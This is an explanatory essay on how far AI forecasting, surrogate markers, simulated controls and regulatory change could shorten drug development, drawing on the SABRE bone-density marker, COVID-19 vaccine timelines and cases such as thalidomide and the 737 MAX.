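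*Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials* (Vilaca, Lui and colleagues, 2025) analyzes data on osteoporosis drugs from 22 placebo-controlled trials with 122,235 participants.

| When the trial measured hip bone density | R² for spine fractures seen on X-rays | R² for all clinical fractures |
|---|---|---|
| After 12 months | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| After 24 months | 0.73 | 0.71 |

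The later measurement predicts fractures better, so a company that wanted to save a year would have to accept a weaker marker. Part of the gap is because the two rows include different trials. In 12 trials that had both measurements, the figure for spine fractures rose only from 0.70 to 0.78. All these numbers are uncertain. For example, the 0.71 is based on 7,353 people with fractures, but its 95% confidence interval still runs from 0.32 to 0.83.

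Vilaca and colleagues estimate from the same graph that a drug can be expected to reduce clinical fractures if it raises hip bone density by at least 2 percentage points more than placebo over 24 months.

### Twelve years for bone density

Doctors have measured bone density since the 1980s, and nearly every osteoporosis trial records it. SABRE, the project to have it accepted as a trial endpoint, therefore needed no new patients. It still took 12 years, according to *Why validating an endpoint took twelve years*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. The dates for 2023 and 2024 come from announcements by the bone-research society that supported the project (ASBMR 2023, 2024).

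| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Academics start SABRE to pool data from earlier trials |
| 2018 | They have analysed the data and apply to the FDA's programme for qualifying markers |
| November 2023 | They submit the full plan |
| March 2024 | The FDA promises a ruling within ten months |
| July 2025 | The FDA lets one company, Entera Bio, use bone density in its pivotal trial |
| December 2025 | The FDA accepts the marker for any company, 11 months later than promised |

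The SABRE team spent most of the first five years getting the data. They wanted records of more than 150,000 people in 50 trials, held by many companies. Some datasets had changed owners in mergers, so the team had to trace them and negotiate legal terms for each. The researchers did this alongside their teaching and clinical work, on about $2 million in total, or 0.4% of the cost of a $500 million fracture trial. Any company can use the marker once the FDA accepts it, so none had much reason to fund the work. The team spent the other seven years on the FDA's process, which nobody had completed before.

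AI could have helped with some of this. One of SABRE's leaders told IFP that more staff to handle the data would have sped up the project, and AI can now do much of that work. But AI could not have made the companies sign or made the FDA rule on time.

IFP expects a pivotal trial to need roughly 500 to 1,000 patients now, instead of 10,000 or more, and to cost less than $100 million. But FDA (2025) accepted bone density as a marker only for postmenopausal women who have osteoporosis and are at risk of fracture. Bone density also does not measure a drug's safety, as Kawaguchi (2026) points out in *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD*.

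Smaller trials make uncommon side effects harder to detect. Odanacatib, the drug Merck abandoned because of strokes, fits the SABRE line well, so bone density would have correctly predicted that it prevents fractures. But at the stroke rate in Merck's trial, 1,000 women followed for two years would have had about ten strokes, far too few to reveal the extra risk. Merck might have discovered that risk only after doctors had begun prescribing the drug.

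### When a marker misleads

Bone density had already failed once to predict fractures. *Clinical trial of fluoride therapy in postmenopausal osteoporotic women* (Riggs, O'Fallon and colleagues) describes a four-year trial of 202 women in which fluoride greatly increased the density of the lower spine but did not reduce spine fractures. Other fractures became more common. Fluoride changes the mineral itself, which makes bone denser but more brittle. According to IFP, this result did much to discredit bone density as a marker, and companies have had to run large fracture trials since the mid-1990s.

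SABRE's threshold would not have caught the problem with fluoride, which raised density at two places in the hip by 10% and 12%, at least five times the 2 points that now predict fewer fractures. IFP argues that such a drug would no longer reach patients, because companies must first show in animals that denser bone is also stronger. Still, a marker's reliability depends on the new drug working like the ones in the old trials, and Kawaguchi accepts that a truly new mechanism may need more evidence. If AI is good at finding new mechanisms, existing markers will be least reliable for its most original drugs.

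Relying on a misleading marker can also kill patients. People who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress the extra beats. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that when researchers tested two of these drugs against placebo in 1,498 patients, those on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die, and the trial stopped early after an average of ten months.

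### Forecasting trials with simulated patients

Several companies now use AI to simulate drug trials before the results are known. BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen, simulates patients who meet a trial's entry criteria and the drug's effect on them. In July 2026 it gave Reuters its forecasts for several well-known trials. By early October, six of those trials had reported results, and the company had predicted five correctly, according to *AI companies run virtual human drug trials* (Beasley, 2026).

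| Product | Forecast | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Del-desiran, for muscular dystrophy | No significant benefit | Yes |
| Moderna and Merck's melanoma treatment | Success | Yes |
| Wainua, for heart disease | Weak benefit | Yes |
| Ziltivekimab, for heart disease | Failure in its first trial | Yes |
| Vaxcyte's pneumococcal vaccine | Success | Yes |
| Pelacarsen, for heart disease | Success | No |

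About 58% of Phase III trials succeed, according to the figure Teslo cites. Someone who always predicted success would therefore expect to get three or four forecasts out of six right, and would get at least five right about one time in five. On these six trials, that person would have got only two or three right, because more of them failed than usual. So BioinvestGPT's result is encouraging but could easily be luck. If its true accuracy is five in six, it would need about 25 forecasts to show reliably that it does better than always predicting success.

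Some forecasts also deserve more credit than others. Novartis's chief executive had predicted sales of $5 billion a year for del-desiran, and the company's shares fell 11% when the trial failed, so most investors had evidently expected success. A forecast of "weak benefit", however, is too vague to score easily.

BioinvestGPT did make these forecasts before the results were known, which makes them better evidence than most. It has also forecast failure for two lupus trials of Biogen's litifilimab and for Phase II trials of a Takeda drug in two bowel diseases, with results expected by the end of 2026. Correct forecasts there would prove less than they seem to, because only about 30% of drugs pass Phase II, so Takeda's drug is more likely to fail anyway. For the lupus trials, a Biogen executive told Reuters that AI trained on the poor history of lupus drugs may simply tend to predict failure.

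The one wrong prediction was for pelacarsen, which lowers lipoprotein(a), a particle that carries cholesterol in the blood, but did not reduce heart attacks and strokes. BioinvestGPT's co-founder said the company had got the mechanism wrong. Its simulation was wrong in the same way as a misleading surrogate.

Another team simulated VESALIUS-CV, a trial of the cholesterol drug evolocumab in more than 12,000 people. The simulation predicted a hazard ratio of 0.78, and the real one was 0.75, according to Yesil Science's *AI accurately predicted a major heart drug trial* (2026). The team says it locked the model before the trial results came out in November 2025 (ACC's *VESALIUS-CV*, 2025). But it didn't publish the prediction until August 2026, so outsiders have to rely on the team's claim that the prediction came first. The result was also fairly easy to predict, because evolocumab had already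 reduced heart attacks in an earlier large trial of sicker patients.

The team also ran its model on 22 older heart trials. The model scored 0.83 on F1, which combines the share of its predicted successes that were real with the share of real successes it predicted. Predicting success every time can also produce a high F1. It would score 0.73 at the usual Phase III success rate, and 0.83 if 71% of the comparisons were successes.

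A simulation takes a month or less, so it can help a company decide which trials to run. Avoiding failed trials would free money and volunteers for other drugs, but a trial that goes ahead takes as long as before.

### Computed control groups

A control group shows what would have happened without the drug. If a model could predict that perfectly, a company could give every volunteer the drug and would need only a quarter as many people. Removing the placebo group would halve the number needed, and it would halve again because chance would affect only one group's result.

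Even a small error in the prediction can make a useless drug look effective. Suppose 2% of untreated women would break a bone each year, but the model predicts 2.5%. A useless drug would then seem to prevent a fifth of fractures, and enrolling more women would not expose the mistake. For this reason, regulators accept controls from outside the trial mainly when the disease has a very predictable course and the drug has a large effect. In draft guidance from 2023, the FDA warned that comparisons with outside controls would often be unconvincing.

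Regulators are readier to accept a method that keeps a real, randomised control group. Before treatment starts, the model predicts how each volunteer would do on placebo, and statisticians adjust the results for these predictions. If the predictions have a correlation of ρ with what actually happens, then

patients needed = (1 − ρ²) × patients needed without the model

A correlation of 0.5 would reduce enrolment by a quarter, which would save about four months of the 16.3-month average if volunteers arrive steadily. In 2022 the European Medicines Agency endorsed a version from the American company Unlearn for trials that measure outcomes on a continuous scale. FDA guidance also allows adjustment for characteristics recorded before treatment. If the model is bad, the company loses the saving, but the comparison stays fair because patients are still assigned to treatment at random. Patients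 still have to be followed for just as long.

### Replacing animal tests

American law has not specifically required animal tests since December 2022, when Congress changed the wording to "nonclinical tests". On 21 September 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a rule to make the same change in its regulations and said companies could use non-animal methods "where appropriate". The new definition includes cell tests, organ chips (small devices lined with living human cells) and computer models, according to Nexithon Technologies' *FDA Renamed 'Animal' Out of the Rulebook. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026).

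A company still has to persuade the agency that its method works. According to PharmTech (2026), draft guidance from March 2026 covers what decision the method will support, how closely it reflects human biology, how well it performs technically, and whether it is good enough for its purpose. Companies could gain a lot from replacing animal tests. Testing an antibody drug typically takes 144 monkeys, which are scarce and cost up to $50,000 each, for a total of up to $7.2 million.

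The best-known evidence for organ chips comes from the American company Emulate, which tested its liver chip on 27 drugs. The chip identified 87% of the drugs that harm the liver and raised no false alarms. But only some of the 27 drugs were safe, so by the rule of three the true false-alarm rate could still be above 10%. As of October 2026, the FDA had not qualified the chip. A liver chip can't detect harm to the heart or the brain.

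Animal tests set a low standard for their replacements in some respects. The FDA says more than 90% of drugs that clear animal studies never win approval. Many of those drugs failed for lack of benefit, though, which animal safety tests aren't meant to predict, so the figure is weaker evidence against animal tests than it looks. It also leaves out the compounds that developers dropped because of animal tests. Some of those would have injured people and others might have been good drugs, but nobody knows how often the tests were right because people never took the compounds. The evidence for a new method has the same gap, because researchers can check it only against drugs that people have taken.

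Dropping an animal study saves time only if every regulator agrees. RAPS's *Experts say FDA’s plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* lists international harmonisation among the remaining challenges. A company that also plans to sell in Japan may still have to run the study.

### When an engineer's simulation counts as evidence

Engineers rely on simulation far more than drug developers do, because they know the equations that describe how metal bends and can test a wing until it breaks. Even so, FAA rules let an airliner manufacturer rely on structural analysis only for kinds of structure where experience has shown the method to be reliable. The manufacturer has to run tests for anything else.

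An airliner's wing must withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service. In 2006 Airbus bent an A380 wing until it broke, just short of that load. The company then designed a small reinforcement and corrected its computer model with measurements from the test. This made the model accurate enough to replace a second test in showing that the reinforced wing would hold. An AI trained to imitate such a model can produce results much faster, but it will also reproduce any errors in the model.

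Simulated driving is harder to check. EU rules let a carmaker use it as part of the evidence for approving a driverless car, provided the company shows that the simulator is credible, for example by repeating simulated manoeuvres on a test track. Track tests work well for checking braking distances but less well for checking how other people behave, and a simulated death rate depends heavily on how often the simulated pedestrians step into the road. Simulated miles therefore can't replace real ones in the rule of three.

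A company would need hundreds of millions of real miles to check a simulated death rate directly, and simulation was meant to avoid that wait. It can check more common events, such as hard braking and near misses, much sooner. But these events are then a surrogate for deaths, and someone has to show that software that reduces them also reduces deaths. Simulation is more convincing for comparing two versions of the software in the same recorded situations, because errors in the simulator affect both versions.

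### Could human trials become a formality?

A commenter on Teslo's Asimov Press essay argues that it underestimates much more capable AI. Such an AI might invent highly accurate simulations, or test drugs on organs grown from a patient's cells. If those methods gave answers 100 times faster than trials, with 99% certainty that the results would hold in people, a trial might take only a couple of years. Teslo, however, thinks AI's predictions can improve only as fast as trials supply human data.

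Teslo is right about new mechanisms. Fluoride and pelacarsen both changed their markers as their developers intended, and only trials showed that this didn't help patients. Greater intelligence might have led someone to suspect fluoride sooner, but settling the matter would still have required a measurement.

But Teslo's argument is too strong as a general rule. Human data also come from genetics, hospital records and tissue samples. Companies also already hold a lot of trial data that few people have pooled and analysed, as SABRE found. For a new drug that works like existing ones, an AI with access to all these data might predict the benefit very well.

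An AI that could predict trial results would still have to prove it. By the rule of three, showing that its forecasts are right at least 99% of the time takes about 300 correct ones in a row. It could build that record without delaying any trials, because hundreds of Phase III trials finish every year and it could register a prediction for each. Epstein and Niazi, writing for the Petrie-Flom Center, also want models tested against patients' outcomes, not just against other models. But 300 correct forecasts about familiar kinds of drug would be little evidence that it could predict results for the first drug of a new kind.

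If a drug were so good that every patient was healthy within months, a small, short trial would be enough to prove the benefit, even without a simulation. Checking for late harms would take much longer. These harms are also the hardest to simulate, because a model can't learn to predict an injury that no one has yet recorded.

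## How fast could development go if the rules changed?

The first COVID-19 vaccines are the best test so far. Before 2020, a new vaccine typically took 10 to 15 years to develop, and the fastest, for mumps, took about five, according to *A Review of the Progress and Challenges of Developing a Vaccine*. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine went from the virus's genome to emergency authorisation in just over 11 months, and Pfizer and BioNTech's took a week less.

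### From genome to authorisation

The table follows Moderna's vaccine. The dates up to March come from *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*.

| Date in 2020 | Event | Days since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Chinese authorities share the virus's genome | – |
| 13 January | Moderna and US government scientists settle the vaccine's design | 2 |
| 16 March | The first volunteer gets a dose | 63 |
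| 27 July | Phase III begins | 133 |
| 16 November | Moderna reports its first Phase III results | 112 |
| 30 November | Moderna applies for authorisation | 14 |
| 18 December | The FDA authorises the vaccine | 18 |

An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two of the 342 days, and an instant review would have saved 18. But *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race* explains that the design took only two days because scientists had already learned which protein to target from years of work on the related SARS and MERS viruses. AI might save much more time on a virus that nobody had studied.

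The companies developing COVID-19 vaccines kept all three trial phases but overlapped them. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), every company that had reached Phase III by January 2021 began it before finishing Phase I, though each first collected safety and antibody data from a small group. At least half of the companies started human trials before completing some of their animal studies. They relied partly on tests of earlier vaccines made by the same method, and one company had more than ten such studies. Another said it reviewed its Phase II data in three weeks before starting Phase III, instead of the usual six months, which saved time without reducing the evidence.

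Overlapping steps is expensive because a company that builds up production before the trial ends may have to throw the product away. The US government took on much of this risk through Operation Warp Speed, which had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020. Moderna received $955 million for its trials, according to *Perceptions of the safety, development, and approval process*. Pfizer took no development money from the programme, but Germany supported its vaccine with $445 million. The United States promised Pfizer $2 billion for 100 million doses if the vaccine worked, according to *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*.

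The programme backed six vaccines, and only two were ready within a year. Johnson & Johnson's followed in February 2021 and Novavax's in July 2022. AstraZeneca's and Sanofi's never reached the American market. The 11-month timetable is therefore the best result among six vaccines that all had political priority.

### What the companies still had to wait for

In October 2020 the FDA asked that Covid vaccine trials follow at least half of their volunteers for at least two months after the last dose. Krause and Gruber (2020), both FDA vaccine officials, argued in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* that public confidence would depend partly on how long the trials followed people.

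Moderna gave its two doses 28 days apart. Even if all 30,000 volunteers had joined on the first day, the company could not have applied before 24 October. It applied 37 days later, mainly because enrolment took until late October. Medical Xpress (2020) noted that only the first few volunteers would complete the follow-up by the end of October.

The trials also had to wait for people to catch COVID-19. Pfizer had planned to look at its results after 32 cases but dropped that analysis, and by the time it looked there were 94. Prasad and Haslam (2024), in *COVID-19 vaccines*, argue that this and other changes delayed the results until just after the US presidential election, with no clear scientific benefit. They may be right about the results, but the delay probably didn't hold up the vaccine, because Pfizer also needed two months of safety data before it could apply. It announced on 9 November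 that the vaccine worked, and applied on 20 November, once it had that data.

The emergency route changed the rules. A full licence normally requires six months of follow-up, according to *Marketing authorization of COVID-19 vaccines across UK, EU, and the US*. Pfizer's vaccine got its full licence in August 2021, eight months after its emergency authorisation.

### Why few products could repeat it

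COVID-19 was spreading fast during Moderna's trial. People in the placebo group fell ill at a rate of about 5.7% a year, or roughly 70 cases a month among 15,000 people. If the disease had been a tenth as common, the 90 placebo cases in Moderna's first results would have taken about 13 months to appear. The vaccine also worked very well, with only five of the 95 cases occurring among people who had received it.

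A COVID-19 treatment moved at a similar speed to the vaccines. Regeneron began a Phase III trial of its antibody treatment in early June 2020, had results by September and received authorisation in November, according to *Advancing development of medical countermeasures*. But that trial also had plenty of patients and an outcome that appeared within weeks. A trial of an Alzheimer's drug has neither advantage, because the disease takes years to progress.

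The organisation behind the vaccines was temporary too. *Maintaining Warp Speed* describes the programme as time-limited, reactive and specific to COVID-19. Once the first vaccines existed, the programme shifted from research to buying and distributing doses.

### Three forecasts

Amodei expects powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI soon surpasses people at everything and governments waive rules to exploit it.

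| | Parallel work | Repeated trials | Legal change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Hundreds of discoveries pursued at once | "A few tries", at about a year per drug | Simpler trials, perhaps in new jurisdictions |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Limited, because societies restrict experiments on people | Slow wherever errors are costly | Strict rules stay, for good reason |
| *AI 2027* | Robots build factories that build more robots | Medicines still go through the FDA | Governments waive rules for factories and laboratories |

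Amodei's forecast begins with research tools. He estimates that major discoveries such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, made about once a year, drive more than half of progress in biology, and that more talent could increase their rate at least tenfold. Scientists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. He is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one year, because some experiments have to follow others.

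His "few tries" would easily fit into ten years at the pace of the vaccines. A company could make ten attempts in a row at Moderna's speed, or six at the 19 months Pfizer's vaccine took to get a full licence. It could complete only one at 8.9 years, the length of a typical clinical programme in 2024. Failures often come early, so a company can usually start again sooner, but ordinary trials would still have to become several times faster for the forecast to hold.

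Doing everything in parallel would also be expensive. By the end of 2020, Warp Speed had committed about $2.2 billion for each vaccine it backed. The FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year, and ten times as many at that price would cost roughly $1.1 trillion a year, though most drugs would cost far less because much of Warp Speed's money bought doses for a whole country. Finding volunteers may be harder than finding money, because almost any adult could join a COVID-19 trial, but a trial for a rare disease can only enroll patients who have it.

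Amodei thinks that even the vaccines took too long and that regulators arguably should have approved them in about two months. Giving two doses and waiting for immunity to build takes about six weeks, which would have left little more than two weeks to count cases. So regulators would have had to rely on antibody levels or on challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers.

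Antibody levels could have been misleading. The German company CureVac made a vaccine with similar technology, aimed at the same protein, and it too produced antibodies in early trials. In a trial of about 40,000 people, it was only 48% effective, though new variants may partly explain this. A challenge trial would have exposed the weakness sooner, but such trials have too few volunteers to test safety well.

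Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 ways organisations use predictions to make decisions about individuals, such as assessing criminal risk. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They attribute this largely to safety, because complex models fail in ways that tests miss. For example, a tool from the software company Epic seemed accurate at predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and by then the prediction was of little use.

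They also argue that societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let developers rapidly scale up experiments on people. The COVID-19 vaccines are a counterexample. Pfizer and Moderna enrolled more than 70,000 people within months because the danger of waiting was obvious. But the trials also support a weaker version of the argument, because no company went straight to a large trial and the FDA tightened its requirements despite the urgency.

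Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence concerns AI that makes decisions rather than AI that designs products. A hospital has to trust a sepsis tool every day, but a patient can take an AI-designed pill without trusting the AI, as long as they trust the trial. Amodei makes the related point that medicines generally get used once they exist. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore seems stronger for self-driving cars than for drugs.

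The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* lists regulation as an obstacle alongside the need to build products and to change how organisations work. The last two would remain even if governments waived every rule.

In one of the two endings of the scenario *AI 2027*, the United States and China are racing to build weapons in 2028. They create special economic zones where AI plans production and governments waive red tape, and by the end of the year the zones are making a million robots a month. New medicines still move through the FDA at an "excruciatingly slow" speed, though faster than ever before. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, discusses regulation and factory construction as possible bottlenecks.

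Warp Speed shows that a government can clear some obstacles for factories. Army engineers oversaw construction, the State Department hurried visas for foreign technicians, and officials gave 18 supply contracts priority over other orders, though such priority delays other customers. Even so, staff at one vaccine factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that used to ship within a week. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million of the 200 million doses due by the end of March. Waiving rules would not have produced the missing materials, so the scenario depends more on its robots than on zones where rules are waived.

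A zone for medicines would have a different weakness. Montana passed a law in 2025 that lets licensed clinics sell drugs that have completed only Phase I trials. Patients there can get a drug years earlier, but if they all buy and take the drug, there is no control group for testing whether it works.

### Can countries compete on speed?

Competition between countries can lead them to change their rules. The United States began reforming its rules for early clinical trials because companies were moving those trials to Australia and China. During the pandemic, governments competed to have the first vaccine.

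Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine on 11 August 2020, after tests on 76 people and before Phase III. Large-scale vaccination began in Moscow on 5 December. Britain, which waited for Pfizer's Phase III results, started three days later. Approving a vaccine four months early gained Russia very little, partly because it could not yet make enough doses.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that countries will race to lower safety standards, because accidents mostly hurt the country that allows them. They point out that there was an arms race in nuclear weapons but none in nuclear power. But Russia's decision is evidence that governments sometimes take such risks for prestige.

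A country with fast approvals can't approve a product for sale in a country with slow ones. Eli Lilly and its Chinese partner Innovent asked the FDA to approve sintilimab, a drug already on sale in China, for lung cancer. They had run their main trial only in China, and in March 2022 the FDA turned them down and recommended a trial in several countries. A nuclear reactor likewise needs a licence from the country where it will be built.

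Governments can reduce this duplication by accepting each other's decisions. Since January 2024 Britain's drug regulator has been able to rely on approvals by trusted agencies abroad, and it aims to decide the simplest cases within 60 days. Such an arrangement lasts only while the agencies trust each other. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the American regulator did.

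### What hurry has cost

The German company Grünenthal began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957 without testing whether it could harm unborn babies. Many women took it for morning sickness, and more than 10,000 babies had severe malformations before the company withdrew it in Germany in November 1961.

An American company applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960. The law then let a drug go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the clock each time. She was worried about nerve damage and did not know at first that the drug caused birth defects, but she held it back for 14 months. The delay protected American families because the drug was already on sale in other countries, and evidence of the birth defects arrived from there in that time.

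Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a hurry to match a new Airbus model. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of its checking, and it left Boeing to assess much of the plane's new flight-control system. Late in development, Boeing made that system more powerful, and key FAA engineers did not know. A fault in a single sensor could make the system push the nose down repeatedly, and this happened in two crashes that killed 346 people.

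The FAA then grounded the aircraft for 20 months. It took over the final inspection of every new MAX and began returning that work to Boeing only in September 2025. Delegation had worked for decades while flying became safer, so the crashes are better evidence against hiding important changes from the regulator than against all delegation.

Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease based on an early marker, if the company confirms the benefit later. Ian Liu and colleagues examined 46 such approvals of cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017. More than five years on, confirming trials had shown a benefit to patients for only 20, and companies had withdrawn ten. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. The same policy brought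 HIV patients effective drugs years earlier, so much of the problem is how long companies and regulators take to follow up.

**Rare side effects.** A slower trial would also have missed some of the harms that people blame on rushed development. The FDA authorised Johnson & Johnson's vaccine on 27 February 2021 and paused its use in mid-April, after reports of unusual blood clots. The agency later counted about three cases per million doses. By the rule of three, a trial would need about a million vaccinated people to rule out a harm that rare.

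The US swine flu campaign of 1976 had a similar problem. Prasad and Haslam recall that the vaccine led to hundreds of cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. The pandemic that officials feared never came, so the vaccine had almost no benefit to offset the harm.

### What delay has cost

When the FDA authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine, the disease had killed more than 300,000 Americans and over 1.7 million people worldwide, according to *Serious Adverse Events Following COVID-19 Vaccination*. The American total had passed 449,000 by 5 February, an average of about 2,800 deaths a day. At that rate, 50,000 people would die during an 18-day review like Moderna's. An instant decision would have saved far fewer, because there were not enough doses and immunity takes weeks to develop.

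Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated the cost of slow review in ordinary times. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and approvals have become faster. The economists calculated how much earlier drugs reached the market as a result, and used sales to estimate that the extra time was worth between $14 billion and $31 billion to patients and companies. Valuing a year of life at $100,000, they converted this gain to between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life.

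They also estimated the harm, using drugs that companies submitted after the fees began and later withdrew for safety reasons. Even on extreme assumptions, the loss was about 56,000 years of life, so the gain was at least two and a half times as large. They calculated the gain by converting a sum of money into years of life, rather than by counting patients who lived longer.

Asking for less evidence is riskier than reviewing it faster, but it can be right when a disease is deadly enough. The usual standard allows a 2.5% chance that a useless drug passes a trial. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat weighed the harm of approving bad drugs against the harm of rejecting good ones, and concluded that for pancreatic cancer the chance should be about 25%. By Schoenfeld's formula, a trial with 90% power would then need only 36% as many events. But more useless drugs would pass, and doctors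 could not tell from the approval alone which ones they were.
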